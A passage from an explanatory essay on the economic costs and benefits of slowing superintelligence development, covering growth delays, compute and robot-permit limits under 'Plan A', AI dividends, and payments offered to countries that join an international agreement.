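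Permitted AI reduces the loss. If it let the economy double every two years during the delay, output per person would reach $640,000, and the country would be only five years behind one that had doubled its output every year. The difference would also matter less to people than the dollar figures suggest. An increase from $20,000 to $40,000 can pay for a safer home and better food, while an increase from $10 million to $20 million changes much less. If people valued every doubling equally, the slower path would still give them half the benefit of the faster one over those ten years.

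A permanent promise could mean giving up more abundance, because the faster growth would never begin. But no economy can double every year for long. Once energy and land limited growth in both economies, the one with expert-level AI might gradually catch up with the one that had superintelligence, unless superintelligence found ways around those limits that human experts could not.

### Limits on computing power

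Limits on computing power could take away useful services, depending on whether they apply to research or to serving customers. Rodriguez and Cox list a proposal to make companies spend 80% of their computing power on customers and 20% on research. If a company now divides its computing power evenly between the two, this rule would give customers 60% more without adding any chips.

A limit on the total supply of computing power would be harder on customers. *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes that the United States and China limit how many gigawatts of new data centers anyone can build. Hospitals, schools and software companies would then have to bid against one another for computing power, and those with the least money would lose. More efficient software could do more with the same supply, unless the agreement also restricted research on efficiency.

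Plan A lets the supply of chips grow quickly, but its controls could still affect ordinary buyers. Astral Codex Ten explains that if production of consumer hardware were on course to about double, governments might need to cap sales or require manufacturers to redesign the chips so that nobody could train AI on them. Permits would also make robots more expensive. *Plan A by AI 2040* puts the price of a permit at about $200,000, and the reviewer expects it to be higher. At $200,000 per permit, a robot that cost $20,000 to make would cost its buyer $220,000, so a small farm or care home might have to keep doing the work by hand.

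### Whether the output reaches people

More output does not automatically reach poor people. Most people live on wages, and Trammell and Korinek find that full automation could raise or lower wages. Anthropic has modeled three scenarios for the American economy up to 2030, without saying how likely any of them is. In the most extreme, growth reaches 15% a year and workers' share of income falls from 60% to 45%. With that smaller share, total output would have to rise by a third to keep total wages where they were.

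Companies and politicians have proposed giving everyone a share of the profits from AI. Small (2026), in *Sam Altman Says AI Will Soon Cause Widespread Job Loss*, describes OpenAI's plan for a national fund that would pay Americans directly, along with trials of a four-day week at full pay. But Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI* (2026) reports that two American proposals for public stakes in AI companies leave open who would run the fund and how the money would reach households.

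Plan A would fund its dividend by charging for computing and robot permits. According to Benzinga, each American adult would get $45,000 in 2032 and $1 million in 2035. Astral Codex Ten gives a different schedule, from $25,000 in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, and explains that the amounts adjust for a steep fall in prices. A million dollars for every adult would be more than eight times what the United States now produces in a year. If the economy grew only 4% a year, it would be far too small to fund such a payment. People might still benefit from cheaper goods, particularly if competition among many companies selling similar AI kept prices low.

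National dividends would not go to people in other countries. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) examines whether AI could repeat what happened in the Industrial Revolution, when the countries that industrialized first became far richer than the rest. Robots in rich countries might make the clothes and electronics that poorer countries now export, and the poorer countries could not tax the robots' owners.

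Plan A has the American government pay adults outside the United States and China an average of $1,200 a year, rising to $10,000 by 2035. Even $1,200 a year is about $3.30 a day, just above the World Bank's line for extreme poverty. But the American dividend would be 100 times the foreign one in 2035. A commenter on *Job-less Utopia* says Plan A makes the foreign payment smaller only because equal payments seemed politically implausible.

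### Sharing as a reward for joining

An agreement could also encourage countries to join by offering payments and access to permitted AI, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty does with peaceful nuclear technology. Astral Codex Ten writes that under Plan A, countries that followed the rules would get data centers on their territory, access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth. *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes letting countries that are far behind build additional data centers to serve their own people.

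For a poor country, the payments could be large relative to the economy. Kenya has roughly 30 million adults, so $1,200 each would come to about $36 billion a year, more than a quarter of what the country now produces. Kenya can't build a superintelligence, but its government could promise to let inspectors in and not to host other countries' secret projects. Losing the payments would be a serious penalty for breaking those promises.

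The reward would influence the United States and China less. Both can build their own AI, so neither needs the other's permission to use it. Friedman expects Washington to reject the offers that would attract China, such as access to American algorithms. Access would be an even weaker reward if anyone could download a free model almost as good as the permitted ones.

Countries that joined would also have to trust the people paying them to continue. An American president could cut the payments after Kenya's exporters had lost their customers to robots, and Kenya could threaten little in response. Data centers in Kenya would leave it with something if the payments stopped, but only if they could run without the kind of foreign permission that Plan A uses to prevent cheating.
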